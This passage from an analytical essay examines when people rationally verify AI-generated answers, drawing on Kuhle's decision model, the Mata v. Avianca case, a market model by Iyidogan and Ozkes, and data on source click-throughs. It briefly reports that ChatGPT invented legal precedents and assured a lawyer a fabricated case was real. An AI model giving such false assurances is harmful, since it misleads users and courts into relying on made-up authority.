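In Kuhle's example, using a correct result gains 1 and using an incorrect one loses 2. When verifying costs 0.2, readers ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and verify everyone in between. At a cost of 0.5, they verify only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. At a cost of two thirds, they verify nobody and trust any author who is right at least 67% of the time. As writing becomes free, the cost of verifying approaches two thirds. Readers still verify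 as many papers as before, but the share of papers they verify approaches zero.

The range of authors whose work gets checked widens again if AI reduces the attention that a check takes proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing. Cheap checker models could have this effect if their verdicts are good enough to replace a reader's own check.

Readers with limited attention may ask an AI to summarise the literature instead of reading it. Kuhle supposes that each careful paper is independently right with probability q, while a share s of all papers repeat one AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, correct papers make up q(1−s) of a large literature, so a summary that reports the majority view is wrong once s exceeds 1 − 1/(2q). If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary is wrong when more than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's answer.

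Kuhle has no data of his own, but cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged the same paper under different names. 23% recommended rejection when the only author listed was a Nobel laureate, compared with 48% when the paper was anonymous and 65% when the only author listed was a junior co-author. So reputation affects how readers treat a paper, as Kuhle's model assumes. But the experiment doesn't show that referees checked the laureate's version less. And because they were all given a paper to review, it can't show whether people check a smaller share of papers when papers become easier to write.

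### Who pays and who bears the loss

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed precedents that ChatGPT had made up. They had not searched for the case names in a legal database, which anyone with access to one could have done in minutes. The lawyer who had done the research told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was.

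One of the decision model's two explanations for skipping a check like this is that the person thinks an error is very unlikely. In the worked example, anyone who puts the chance of error below 3.4% gains nothing from checking. The lawyer's account fits this explanation, although he did do a check of sorts, using a procedure that could pass an invented case as easily as a real one.

The other explanation is that the person deciding whether to check doesn't bear most of the loss from a wrong answer. In the worked example, acting on a wrong answer loses 100 and the check is worth 3.8. If the person deciding bears only 40 of that loss but still loses the full 20 by abstaining, the check is worth nothing to them, because it can change their decision only when an error would lose them more than about 46. The other 60 falls on people who had no say. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers had to look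 for cases that didn't exist, and the judge had to deal with the result. The court fined the lawyers who cited those cases, and their firm, $5,000, which shifted some of the loss to the people who could have prevented it.

The outcome alone can't show which explanation is right, but the remedy depends on it. A warning about invented cases helps someone who underestimates the risk, but does little if the person already knows the risk and leaves others to bear it.

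The company that supplies the answer could also pay for the check. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which firms buy answers from AI developers and resell them. A firm can put effort into verifying each answer, but customers see only whether an answer turns out to be wrong, and they leave for good if one does. If firms place no value on future business, none of them verifies anything. Otherwise, they verify more and charge more as the share of customers who would lose a lot from an error rises. This would lead to more checking in law and medicine than in entertainment.

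Iyidogan and Ozkes illustrate the result with invented numbers and don't test it on a real market. The result also depends on customers noticing every error. The treasurer would discover the wrong deadline only after filing late, and only if OSCR's red line led them to check the rule again. Someone who reads a wrong date in a search summary may never find out. If customers miss most errors, a firm that lets errors through loses few customers and has little reason left to verify its answers.

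### When it makes sense not to check

Rarely checking answers can be reasonable. Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, close to the rate Oumi found for Google's summaries on short factual questions, and opening a source takes a minute, corrects 70% of the errors and never raises a false alarm. Checking would then correct 6.3% of answers, so it is worth the minute only if a wrong answer would do more harm than losing about 16 minutes. Many Google searches are for facts like film credits and sports results, where most errors do less harm than that, but a late annual return does far more.

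Readers also leave some items unchecked because their effort is limited. The simulated readers in *PA-User* verify 34.5% of what they see when checking uses up a limited budget, and 70.2% when it doesn't. When the budget runs out, they accept items they would have preferred to verify. These rates follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't describe real people, but they show that a reader who judges the stakes sensibly can still accept a serious error once they have no effort left for checking.

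People click through to a cited source in 1% of visits. This is about as much checking as they should do if those visits are mostly the ones where an error would do serious harm, but not if people check a search about a medicine no more often than one about a football score. Neither the Pew data nor the experiment by Agarwal and Sen settles which is true, because their published results don't separate high-stakes searches from trivial ones.
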